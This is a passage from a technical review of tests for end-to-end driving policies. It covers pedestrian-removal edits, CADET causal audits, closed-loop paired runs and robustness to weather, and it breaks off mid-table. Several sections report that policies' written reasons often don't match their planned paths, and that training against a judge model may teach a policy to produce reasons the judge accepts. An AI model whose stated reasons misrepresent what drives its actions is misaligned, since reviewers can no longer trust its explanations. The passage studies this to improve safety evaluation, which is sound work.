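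- Exposure is the length of the planned path divided by the distance the human driver covered. The figure is the median over frames.
- Hazard sensitivity covers the cases that call for a reaction, and averages four differences between the plan with the pedestrian visible and the plan without her. They are whether the plan avoids contact, the smallest clearance (up to 1 m), how late the plan first comes within 1 m, and the average clearance. The scale runs from −1 to 1.
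- Scaling is the rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and the braking needed to stop short of the pedestrian.
- Specificity covers the cases that call for no reaction. It is 1 if removing the pedestrian leaves the plan unchanged, and it falls exponentially as the plan moves.
- The lighting exam divides the average $F$ by the average $I$.

Suppose the plan made without the pedestrian in view would come within 1 m of her after 1.5 seconds and then hit her. With her in view, the plan stays at least half a metre away, comes within 1 m after 2 seconds and has half a metre more clearance on average. The differences in collision, closest distance, time to come within 1 m and average clearance count as 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.46 (Yang and colleagues compress the last one so that it can't exceed 1). Hazard sensitivity is their average, 0.54. The recorded human paths score 0.57, and none of the policies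 scores above 0.10.

| Policy | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting ratio | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible / removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6 / 9.2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1 / 6.1 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1 / 29.8 |
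| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2 / 11.2 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5 / 36.6 |
| Human, from the recording | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.13 | — | — | — |

A collision here means that the plan overlaps the pedestrian's recorded movement. The "removed" runs took her out of the policy's input but still scored the plan against that movement, so the small differences between the two figures are as informative as the figures themselves. Including the pedestrian in the input prevented a collision about as often as it caused one. It prevented nine and caused five for DiffusionDrive, and prevented 21 and caused 30 for SimLingo.

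The lighting ratios mean that removing a pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as the night-style edit did. A policy that can't detect pedestrians would score a perfect 1 on specificity, so specificity has to be read together with hazard sensitivity. Alpamayo-1.5, for example, has the best specificity in the table but almost no hazard sensitivity.

### How a short plan passes for a safe one

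DiffusionDrive has few collisions, and on the Boston frames it had the fewest close approaches. But it plans to cover only half the distance the human drivers did. Suppose a human driver would travel 15 m in the next 2.5 seconds and a pedestrian is crossing 10 m ahead. A policy that plans to travel 7.5 m doesn't reach her within the test, whether it has detected her or not. On the road, the car would replan, keep going and reach the crossing point a second or two later. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rises only from 7.6% to 9.2% when it can't see the pedestrian, so most of its apparent safety doesn't depend on seeing her.

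AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 plan about as far as a human would, and they don't yield. SimLingo plans more than twice as far and has the most collisions. Yang and colleagues conclude that planned distance, not perception, explains the collisions. That is broadly right, but distance can't account for all the differences. AutoVLA plans a slightly shorter path than Alpamayo-1.5 and has almost three times its collision rate. DiffusionDriveV2 plans further than DiffusionDrive or LTF and has the lowest collision rate of all. Its collision rate also falls the most when the pedestrian is visible, although the difference of three percentage points probably represents only a few cases.

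Policies with these profiles need different repairs. Retraining DiffusionDrive to drive at a normal pace could remove the only thing keeping it away from pedestrians, so a developer who did this would have to repeat the hazard test.

### Leaderboard rank near pedestrians

Yang and colleagues scored the six policies on all 783 Singapore scenes in NAVSIM's test set, and then on the 246 with a pedestrian near the car's path. They used the second-version score for both. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.09. AutoVLA fell from first place to fifth, and DiffusionDriveV2 fell from third to last. Staying on the road and obeying the map accounted for 95% of the spread in the full score. The nuScenes displacement error was even less informative, since deleting the pedestrian changed it by at most 0.07 m.

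They also ranked the policies by how often each kept at least 1.5 seconds away from the pedestrian in the Singapore scenes. This ranking had a correlation of 0.09 with the NAVSIM ranking, 0.43 with the nuScenes error, and 0.83 with specificity measured on the Boston frames.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. With six policies, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and Yang and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. The rate of collisions with pedestrians on the unedited nuScenes frames did almost as well, at 0.81. A developer who only wants to rank policies by how safely they drive near pedestrians can count close approaches in those frames. The edits help explain the ranking by showing whether a policy kept clear because of the pedestrian.

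### Moving to another city, and how many frames it takes

Traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Yang and colleagues used 88 Boston frames to make seven predictions about the policies' behaviour in Singapore, and fixed them before calculating any Singapore result. They then tested them on 148 frames and five policies. (NVIDIA released Alpamayo-1.5 too late for the sixth place.)

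Four predictions held. The lighting edit again moved every plan further than the pedestrian did, SimLingo again had the most collisions, and the policies kept roughly the same order on exposure and on specificity. The specificity correlation was 0.60, exactly the minimum Yang and colleagues had set, and with only five policies this is weak support.

Three predictions failed. The first required more than 70% of the individual values to stay within their Boston margins of error, but only 60% did. Hazard sensitivity stayed low, but 148 frames were too few to rule out values above 0.15 for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2. The third failed prediction concerned a measure of the direction of plan changes that Yang and colleagues have since dropped. A developer could reasonably use a test in one city to predict which policy will plan furthest in another, but not to predict the values themselves.

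Yang and colleagues also estimated how many frames each verdict needs, by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the 170 frames that all six policies shared.

| Verdict | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| Lighting moves the plan more than the pedestrian does | 14 at most |
| Planned distance differs from the human's | 51 at most for four policies; hundreds or thousands for AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, which are close to the human distance |
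| Order of the six policies on exposure | about 10 |
| Order of the six policies on specificity | about 40 |
| Hazard sensitivity differs from zero | 57 to 1,326 (SimLingo's estimate is too close to zero to settle) |

The most important verdict for safety takes the most effort to reach, because few frames contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction. A tester can reduce this effort by selecting such frames in advance. The figures could also be too low, because several frames often come from one recording and aren't independent.

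### How much weight the numbers can bear

The Check-Up is an open-loop test, so each result is a plan made at a single moment. A policy that starts braking half a second later, when the pedestrian is closer, looks the same as one that never brakes.

Changing the speed input caused further problems. The images still came from cars that were mostly standing still. AutoVLA takes four successive frames, so in those scenes it received a motionless view together with a speed of 8 m/s, a combination no recording would contain. The pedestrian was also recorded walking in front of a stationary car, and might have waited if the car had been approaching. Some collisions may have been impossible to avoid by braking. By Yang and colleagues' formula, a car travelling at 8 m/s towards a pedestrian 5 m away needs a deceleration of 10.7 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. Even then,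 a policy that took the pedestrian into account should have planned to brake hard, but the median plan hardly changed.

The flaws in the edits are too small to explain the main result. If 8.5% of removals failed completely, $F$ would be too low by about 8.5%, but the lighting ratios would have to at least double to reach 1. On edits that the detector had confirmed, the ratios were between 0.30 and 0.64. Unlike failed removals, the painted patches make $F$ slightly too large.

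Yang and colleagues edited only the front camera images, and for the vision-language-action models they kept only frames where the pedestrian appeared in no other view. This excludes many pedestrians at the side of the car, including some it would meet while turning.

The night-style edit is the weakest part. It has no headlights, glare or street lamps, and a careful driver slows down in the dark, so a changed plan isn't always a mistake. But DiffusionDrive planned to go 37% faster in the darkened images, SimLingo 16% and LTF 12%, and their plans passed 24 to 47 cm closer to the pedestrian. Both changes are hard to justify. The result shows that image processing can change these policies' plans considerably, but it is little evidence of how they would drive on a real night.

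The pass marks are also Yang and colleagues' own. A specificity of 0.8, for example, corresponds to a shift of about 11 cm, which may not matter in a wide lane. The comparison with human drivers doesn't depend on a pass mark, but it isn't quite fair either, because the human's path differs from the policy's for reasons other than the pedestrian. Still, the gap between 0.10 and 0.57 is large enough to justify requiring the developer of such a policy to show in closed loop that the car yields.

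### Random plans and irrelevant objects

Some policies start from random noise and plan a slightly different path each time. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed 3,062 objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes images and ranked them by how far each removal moved the average plan of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. When they repeated the test with three random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and 39.7% of those ranked in the top three stayed there.

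In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path. These examples look like causal confusion, but the rankings are so unstable that some of them will be due to chance. Removing larger objects changed the plan more, but it also requires painting over more of the image, so part of that effect could be an artefact. Panda and colleagues blanked all the other cameras and gave the policy a single still image, which is far from its normal input.

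A tester can measure a policy's randomness by running the unedited scene many times with different seeds. An edit has had an effect only if it changes the plan more than changing the seed does. Yang and colleagues instead fixed DiffusionDrive's seed, which removes the noise from each comparison of an edited scene with its original, but a single seed may not be typical.

Manalu and colleagues removed from the scene an object that the policy had named in its own written reasons. In every case they inspected, the policies stopped mentioning the object after it was removed, but the path didn't always change. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated decision from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed almost the same. They give examples of this mismatch but no rate. Testers therefore have to compare the path as well as the explanation.

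In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed lead vehicles, inserted pedestrians and changed the weather. They report that their planner's internal summary of the scene responds mainly to the edits that should change a decision. This is encouraging, but the summary could change without the plan changing.

### Paired runs in closed loop

In a closed-loop version, the car drives the whole scene twice, once with the pedestrian and once without. This needs a simulator that can add or remove individual objects. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs real streets as a fixed background with separate, movable road users, which would make the two runs possible.

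In the closest published experiment, *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran 288 difficult NAVSIM scenarios for six seconds each, with and without working brake lights and indicators on the other vehicles. Alpamayo-1.5's path changed by more than 10 cm in 24.3% of scenarios and openpilot's in 21.5%. For Alpamayo-1.5, the lights altered the front camera images in 36% of scenarios, and the path changed in two thirds of those, by 0.77 m on average. Two thirds of 36% is 24%, which accounts for nearly all the changed paths, so the runs seem to have been repeatable when the images were the same.

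This is good evidence that vehicle lights affect both policies. But Hu and colleagues don't report whether the changes were improvements, such as braking earlier behind a braking car. As in a recovery test, two runs can drift far apart after a small early change. A tester who wants the direct effect should therefore look at the first plan that differs between the runs.

An edit can also change what somebody does. *CounterScene* (2026) describes a generative world model, a network that produces new traffic situations from recorded ones. In one example, a vehicle that originally waited at a side road cuts in instead, and the car has to brake hard. Such an edit can test whether the policy responds to the other driver's movement or only to the presence of a vehicle at the junction.

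Yang and colleagues plan to record pairs of real images, with and without a pedestrian, from their own vehicle. A developer with a closed track and a pedestrian dummy could do the same to learn how far to trust results from edited images.

### How errors in a generated scene mislead

A generated scene can make a policy look safer or more dangerous than it is, partly because the simulated drivers may not behave like real ones. Hu and colleagues found that the simulated vehicles in an earlier system, World Engine, typically accelerated or braked about twice as hard as real ones, with a median peak of 4.7 m/s² against 2.3. A policy might hit such a vehicle from behind even though it kept a distance that would be adequate in real traffic. If simulated drivers give way too readily, a policy that pulls out in front of them will seem safer than it is.

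Appearance causes subtler problems. Most reconstructions keep a vehicle's lights as they were recorded. If a car brakes in the simulation with its brake lights off, a policy that normally reacts to brake lights will seem slow. General image editors can change the lights, but Hu and colleagues found that these editors also altered between 4% and 88% of the rest of the vehicle, so the policy might be reacting to those changes instead. Video generators are even less reliable. The best one in *TrafficImag* made the requested change in only 55.0% of cases.

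| Error | Likely effect on the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A shadow or reflection remains after removal | The policy still reacts to the object, so its influence looks too small | Have people inspect the edits |
| The painted area looks unnatural | The plan reacts to the painting, so the object's influence looks too large | Paint a similar area where there was nothing to remove |
| An inserted pedestrian is the wrong size or floats above the road | The policy seems blind to pedestrians | Compare with a real pedestrian or dummy in the same place |
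| Other drivers brake or yield unrealistically | Collisions appear or disappear for the wrong reason | Compare their braking and gaps with recordings |
| Images deteriorate away from the recorded path | The policy brakes for blurs, or fails just as it starts to swerve | Compare results for small and large departures |

Even images that look right to a person may affect the policy differently from real ones. *FlowSim* (2026) points out that the fidelity of such a simulation also depends on whether its images produce the same internal representation in the policy as real images do. The simplest check, which Lin and colleagues made, is to compare the policy's plans for real and reconstructed images of the same moments. These images have to include the objects under test, because a reconstruction can reproduce the street very well but a pedestrian poorly.

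When generating training data, Lin and colleagues also discarded simulated drives that strayed too far from the recorded path, to avoid faulty images. In a pedestrian test, that rule could remove the runs in which the car swerved to avoid the pedestrian. A tester who uses such a limit should report how many runs it removed and how well the car was driving in each run when it crossed the limit.

### If the closed-loop result disagrees

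Suppose a policy has a hazard sensitivity of 0.01 on edited frames, but in simulation the car stops for 95 of 100 pedestrians. The tester should rerun the same 100 scenes with the pedestrians removed. If the car still stops in 90, it isn't stopping for pedestrians, and the closed-loop score has the same fault as DiffusionDrive's short plans. If it drives on in nearly all of them, the policy does respond to pedestrians and the edited-frame test failed to detect it, perhaps because the policy reacts only at close range. The low open-loop figure would no longer be a reason to reject the policy, but the tester would still need to know how close the car gets before it brakes, and whether that leaves enough room on a wet road.

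A policy's plans may also move away from the pedestrian in every edited frame while the car still hits her in closed-loop simulation, because it brakes too late or successive plans alternate between stopping and going. Even though the policy responds to the right cause, that failure should count against release unless the tester can trace it to the simulator.

To find out whether the simulator caused the difference, the tester can give the policy real images of a situation like the one just before the two results diverge, from a track if necessary. If the policy's plans for the real and simulated images differ, neither passes nor failures from that simulator should count until someone has found out why.

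## Testing causes inside the model

A tester with access to the network can remove an object after the policy has detected it. If the tester edits the scene instead, the policy still has to detect whatever is left. Planners such as SparseDrive have an entry, called a query, for each detected road user. If the tester sets one query's feature vector to zero and reruns the planning stage, the change in the path measures how much that object influenced the plan.

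Replacing the pedestrian's query with zeros takes far less work than painting the pedestrian out of several camera views, and it can't leave a shadow in the image. But the planner may never have received a vector of zeros in training, so part of the change may come from the unfamiliar input. Repeating the test with an average query instead of zeros is a simple way to check this.

### How CADET scores an object

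Influence alone doesn't reveal causal confusion, because the car ahead and a mailbox on the pavement may shift the path equally. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, therefore compare an object's influence with an estimate of whether it could physically affect the car. (They are a different group from the one that tested ego history.) Their audit works on a finished policy, without retraining, in four steps:

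1. Remove each object in turn and measure how far the plan moves. Divide by the largest shift in the frame to get the object's influence $I$, between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate its relevance, $\rho=c\cdot\max(\pi,\tau)\cdot\omega$. Here $c$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi$ is how much the object or its predicted movement overlaps the car's path, $\tau$ rises towards 1 as the time to collision shrinks, and $\omega$ is a weight for the type of object, higher for pedestrians and cyclists.
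3. Combine the two as $S=I(1-\rho)(1+\lambda\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is how much the influence varies between environments such as sun and rain, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.
4. Set $S$ to zero if the relevance is 0.6 or more, and flag the object if $S$ exceeds 0.5.

An audit of single frames can't estimate $\sigma$, so the last factor in step 3 is 1. A roadside object with influence 0.8 and relevance 0.05 scores $0.8\times0.95=0.76$, and the audit flags it. The protection rule in step 4 gives a lead car with influence 1.0 and relevance 0.9 a score of 0. Without the rule it would score 0.1, still well below the threshold. No object with a relevance of 0.5 or more can score above 0.5 in a single-frame audit, so the rule doesn't change which objects such an audit flags.

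Because each shift is divided by the largest one in the frame, the most influential object gets an influence of 1 even when no object matters much. The audit then flags that object if it is off the path. An assessor should therefore also ask for the shifts in metres.

### An artificial test with known answers

To check the flags, Guo and colleagues needed scenes in which they knew which objects were irrelevant. They generated 400 scenes as lists of objects, without images, and wrote a simple planner with two deliberate faults. It brakes for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. They compared four ways of finding the objects behind the unnecessary braking. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were spurious, recall is the share of spurious objects that the method flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

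| What the method flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low relevance | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| High influence and low relevance (CADET) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Testing for influence alone also flags the cars that the planner rightly brakes for, and testing for low relevance alone flags every tree. The third method misses the mailboxes because the planner brakes for them in every environment. CADET's F1 stayed at 0.90 or above when Guo and colleagues added noise to the objects' positions, speeds and confidence, but it fell to 0.61 for a planner that relied only weakly on the shortcuts.

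The same group designed the audit, the planner and its faults. The faults involve stationary objects beside the road, the kind of object that gets a low relevance score. The 0.92 therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often a flag would be right on a real street.

### A test that a repair passes by construction

CADET also includes a repair, test-time causal masking, which removes the flagged queries and plans again. Deleting all the low-relevance objects and checking whether the plan stays the same does not reliably test such a repair. If the repair has already removed all those objects, deleting them again changes nothing, so the plan looks perfectly stable whether or not any of them ever influenced it. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this with a rule that masks everything of low relevance, which scored exactly 1.00, the maximum, on all four versions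 of their planner.

A better test inserts a new irrelevant object and runs the whole procedure, including the audit, with and without it. On this test the unrepaired planner scored 0.82 and CADET 0.97. The rule that masks everything of low relevance scored highest, at 0.99, and didn't weaken the planner's response to real hazards. But it removed 67% of all objects, compared with 13% for CADET, and on a real road each removal risks deleting something that matters. Developers should therefore report the share of objects removed and the response to real hazards alongside any stability score. An assessor should also ask how the developer chose the test objects, and whether the repair used the same rule.

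### SparseDrive on real frames

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive on 81 nuScenes frames, about 40 seconds of driving. Removing a relevant object changed the plan by 4.6% on average, 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. The ratio is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the response is large enough, since the Check-Up found that plans could change without avoiding anyone.

Removing the most influential irrelevant object from each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign of occasional severe confusion. But each frame has about 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 measurements will be well above their average even if most of the variation is noise. A fairer comparison would use the largest shift among the same number of relevant objects, though the whole set contained only 64.

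Masking the flagged objects raised the displacement error from 0.89 to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0.00% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that displacement error can't detect a change in what a policy relies on. That agrees with the earlier evidence on ego status, but the error would also change little if the flagged objects had barely influenced the plan to begin with. The stability score rose only from 0.887 to 0.896. Since nobody has labelled which objects in real frames are irrelevant, Guo and colleagues had to use the test that favours the repair. The audit therefore gives fair evidence that SparseDrive relies mostly on relevant objects, but very little evidence that masking improves it.

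### What the audit can't find

The relevance score comes from the policy's own detections. If the detector misses a pedestrian, she has no query to remove or score, so the audit would show no problem even in a frame where the car is about to hit her.

A weak detection may be worse. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian directly in the car's path with a confidence of 0.3, and the planner rightly brakes for her. With a class weight of 1, her relevance is at most 0.3. If her influence is 1, she scores 0.7, the audit flags her as spurious, and the masking step deletes her. A class weight of 1.5 would still leave her score at 0.55. This is a good reason to use CADET for diagnosis and not to run its masking in a moving car.

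The audit also can't remove anything that isn't in the list of objects. SparseDrive's planner receives features from the front camera too, so it could learn to slow down near a certain building even if no query represents the building. Physical relevance also excludes some things that matter to a careful driver, who may slow down for a bus at a stop because a child could run out from behind it.

CADET looks only for objects that influence the plan too much. The same measurements could also reveal objects that the policy may be ignoring, which would have high relevance but almost no influence. For a release decision, these would probably be more urgent to review than the objects with too much influence.

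### Switching off whole inputs

In an earlier Baidu study, *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built a policy for CARLA that combines an overhead view, computed from cameras and LiDAR, with data supplied directly by the simulator. They set one entire input at a time to zero and measured the driving score on routes of about 70 m.

| Input set to zero | Driving score |
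|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Detailed route | 20.6 |
| Target point | 32.6 |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 |
| Overhead view | 51.7 |
| Current speed | 88.6 |
| Past speed | 93.9 |
| Map | 94.6 |
| List of obstacles | 94.9 |
| Stop signs | 94.9 |
| Turn command | 96.6 |

This design has two advantages over CADET's. It measures the effect on driving, and the policy had already handled zeroed inputs in training, when some were randomly blanked. Li and colleagues also edited inputs by hand. When they changed a green light to red in the data, the car braked before the stop line. When they fixed the speed input at 10 m/s, the car accelerated but still avoided obstacles.

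They conclude that the map, the turn command, the stop signs and the obstacle list are insignificant. For obstacles, at least, that could mislead a reviewer, because the overhead view also shows them and the policy can avoid them without the list. Removing only one of two inputs that carry the same information reveals little about whether the policy uses that information, so a tester has to remove both. In the traffic-light test, the score halved although the cameras were still working, so the policy apparently depended on the simulator's data for the colour of the light, which a real car would not have.

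### Written reasons as evidence

Vision-language-action models produce written reasons for their driving plans. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as to public trust. But a written reason is evidence of what caused a plan only if the plan depends on it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some designs produce the text and the path from the same image features, with no explicit link from one to the other.

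The text and the path may agree because something else produced both, as the context does in the causal graph. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues make this point formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026). If the path follows from the stated reasons, the two must be consistent, but they can also be perfectly consistent when the policy computes the path in some other way.

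One way to find out is to train the same model with and without reasons, as Song, Huai and colleagues did in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). They used about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives with its own simulator. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons in the training data after seeing the path the human driver took, so they were explanations after the fact.

| What the model had | Closed-loop score |
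|---|---|
| Cameras, written reasons, and text giving its motion and route | 92.4 |
| The same, without written reasons | 92.6 |
| Motion and route text only | 92.5 |
| Cameras and written reasons only | 79.2 |

Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the first model's reasons with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only to 92.2. They conclude that the reasons are a by-product of training and do not cause the plan.

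The scores alone don't quite prove that. If a model without cameras can score 92.5, the test hardly measures responses to anything visible, and good reasons would have little chance to improve the score. A more direct experiment by Song and colleagues supports the conclusion better. They mirrored the car's recent sideways movement in the text input and left the images unchanged. In every sample they checked, the model still gave correct reasons for, say, a left turn, but then planned a path to the right.

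### Rewriting the reasons

Manalu and colleagues, whose object removals came up earlier, also edited the reasons each policy wrote and measured how far its path moved. After each edit, the policy planned again from the same images with the same random seed. Because any rewording might move the path a little, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured the shift when they blanked the cameras.

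The figures below are average shifts in metres. ORION's figures come from 799 nuScenes-based scenes, and the others come from 349 driving events in an NVIDIA dataset.

| Policy | Reasons deleted | Replaced by filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
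| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to the presence of text than to its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 is the only one of the four models that responds to all three changes of meaning, but even its largest shift is about a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras. The two Alpamayo versions differ only in that the later one was also trained with reinforcement learning, so this training may have strengthened the effect of the text's meaning.

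If changing the text barely changes the path, a reviewer can't read the text as the reason for the path. But the experiment can't show that the policy drives badly. If somebody changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear" while the pedestrian is still in view, a safe policy should ignore the text and stop.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the path ended on the side named in the unaltered text. AutoVLA's did in 66 of 74 cases on the NVIDIA data, Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. AutoVLA's paths usually match its text but hardly depend on the text's meaning, perhaps because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction that shapes both. Alpamayo-1.5's paths depend on the text, yet they match the stated direction no more often than a coin toss would. The measure is crude, since a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right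 of where it started. Measuring movement relative to the lane would be fairer.

### Adding a hazard

Foutter and colleagues instead used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a fire, a wrong-way vehicle or a falling cyclist, to 66 recorded scenes. Gemini, a general-purpose model from Google, then judged whether the policy's reasons responded to the hazard, whether its path did, and whether the path responded because of the hazard named in the reasons.

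Alpamayo-1.5's reasons responded in 16.9% of scenes and its path in 15.4%, but the two were properly linked in only 4.6%. In one scene, its stated plan was to yield to a cyclist, but its path steered without slowing down. Foutter and colleagues' own policy, trained to give consistent reasons, reached 18.2%, 31.8% and 7.6% on the same three measures. They describe the last figure as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with 66 scenes the difference is about five successes against three. None of the policies had trained on generated images, so the low rates are only a rough guide to how they would respond to a real fire.

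The training method has a problem similar to the one Guo and colleagues identified in stability tests. Gemini labelled the examples used to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, to recognise consistent reasons. Pinocchio's outputs then served as the reward for training the policy, and Gemini judged the results. Overall consistency on German roads rose from 27.7% to 61.4%, compared with 43.4% after training on path error alone. Part of the gain could come from the policy learning to give reasons that Gemini labels as consistent. Human raters agreed with Gemini on 87% to 95% of the labels in a sample of 100, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

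A developer might also propose comparing the model's stated reasons with its planned path while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the reasons refer to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. Such a check could catch a mismatch between a stated plan to yield and a path that doesn't yield. It would miss a different kind of failure. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which small changes to the image altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its reasons stayed the same. If the reasons are vague enough, they may be consistent with both actions.

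### Giving stated facts a defined effect

Jain and colleagues tried to make the link between a plan and its causes explicit. They kept a planner called Drive-JEPA fixed and had a separate vision-language model list facts about the scene, such as the colour of the light and the distance to the first required stop. A simple program then rejected any candidate path that conflicted with one of these facts, so every change to the plan has a stated cause that a reviewer can look up.

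On NAVSIM's NavHard set, this raised the score from 41.2 to 43.6. Jain and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the facts caused the gain. The first used facts shuffled in from other scenes and scored 3.5 points lower. The second used no facts and changed the plan in the same frames by taking the planner's next-best path. It scored 2.0 points lower, with a 95% interval of −0.1 to 4.2 for the difference. Much of the gain may therefore have come from abandoning the planner's first choice in those frames. With exact facts from the map and annotations, the score was 3.6 points above the matching control, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.6, which suggests that correct facts help.

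Jain and colleagues also gave the same facts to a learned network that ranks the candidate paths. Removing the facts changed the network's choice in more than a third of frames, so it was using them, but it scored slightly worse with them (35.5) than without them (36.7). A developer who shows only that an input affects the plan therefore hasn't shown that it improves the plan.

The explicit check makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. The simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the frames where the check changed the plan. A fact that the language model misses has no effect, and on real images the model missed about a third of the red lights.

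## Testing robustness to changed conditions

A policy that recovers from every push and yields to every pedestrian in testing has done so only under the conditions tested. Four kinds of change in those conditions need separate robustness tests, because what counts as acceptable driving differs between them.

| Change | How to test it | Reasonable pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensors, for example from rain, glare or a failed camera | Worsen the sensor data in steps | Acceptable driving up to the limit of the operational design domain, then a safe stop |
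| Deliberate attack | Search for the most harmful input that a stated attacker could produce | No dangerous manoeuvre |
| A new city or vehicle | Repeat the whole set of tests there | The same as for the original city or vehicle |
| An unfamiliar situation | Compare a familiar route with an altered copy | Safe behaviour, even if the car only waits |

A single robustness score would let good results in rain make up for poor ones under attack, so the developer should report results for each kind of changed condition separately.

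### Worst case and average

Let $J(\pi,c)$ be the success rate of policy $\pi$ in condition $c$. Then

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\min_{c\in C}J(\pi,c)\qquad R_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\,J(\pi,c)$$

where $C$ is a stated range of conditions and $D$ describes how often each one occurs. The worst case supports a claim about every condition in the range, such as "the policy completes at least 95% of trips whenever visibility is 50 m or more". The average supports a claim about a whole fleet over a year, provided that $D$ matches where and when the fleet drives.

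A good average can hide poor results in a rare condition, as in the earlier heavy-rain example. Averages are even less useful for judging safety against attackers, who can choose the condition.

Testing can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst result so far. An untested condition might be worse, and ruling that out requires a proof.

### Raising the severity in steps

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain how ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that can arise without any part breaking, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. For known unsafe scenarios, testers look for the boundary at which a system becomes unsafe. They also have to search for unsafe scenarios that nobody has anticipated. PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, requires artificial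 edge cases as well but leaves the method open. One way to find the boundary is as follows:

1. Express each condition in the operational design domain as a measurable range, such as visibility of 50 m or more, and extend the range past its limit.
2. Decide in advance what counts as unacceptable driving.
3. Raise the severity in steps, running the same independent scenes in closed loop at each one.
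4. Add more steps around the point where driving becomes unacceptable.
5. Report that point together with the mean drop.

The mean drop can mislead if reported alone. Here are two invented policies and their success rates in fog:

| Visibility | Policy A (%) | Policy B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 98 | 84 |
| 100 m | 98 | 82 |
| 50 m | 97 | 80 |
| 25 m | 31 | 78 |

Policies A and B both average 81%. B looks more robust when judged by the average drop from its result at 200 m visibility, which is 4 percentage points for B and 23 for A. With a pass mark of 95%, however, A passes down to 50 m and B never passes. A could be suitable for an operational design domain that ends at 50 m, as long as the car can tell when visibility drops below that.

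Image-editing libraries usually offer numbered severity levels, but "snow, level 3" doesn't correspond to any particular snowfall. A physical model can help. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulate bad weather for LiDAR by keeping each laser point at distance $d$ with probability $e^{-\alpha d}$. With $\alpha$ = 0.014 per metre, about half the points remain at 50 m and a quarter at 100 m. They used this simple formula because detailed snow models took more than 20 seconds per scan, far too long for a moving car.

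Conditions also occur together. Ten conditions with five levels each have nearly ten million combinations, which is too many to run. Testing the conditions in pairs reduces this to 1,125 combinations, which is feasible in simulation but would miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

### Altered images on a real street

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a policy in a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street with no lane markings, where parked cars partly blocked the lane. The policy was a small direct-control network trained on 150 drives along the same street. It controlled only the steering, while the car held a steady 20 km/h. Software altered the live camera images before they reached the policy.

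The road test covered 36 kinds of alteration. For each one, the testers started at the highest of five severity levels and lowered the severity until the car finished the route. The car finished at the highest level for 21 of the 36. The testers had also measured offline, on a recorded drive, how much each alteration changed the steering command.

| Alteration | Mean squared steering error offline (rad²) | Lowest level that caused a failure | What happened |
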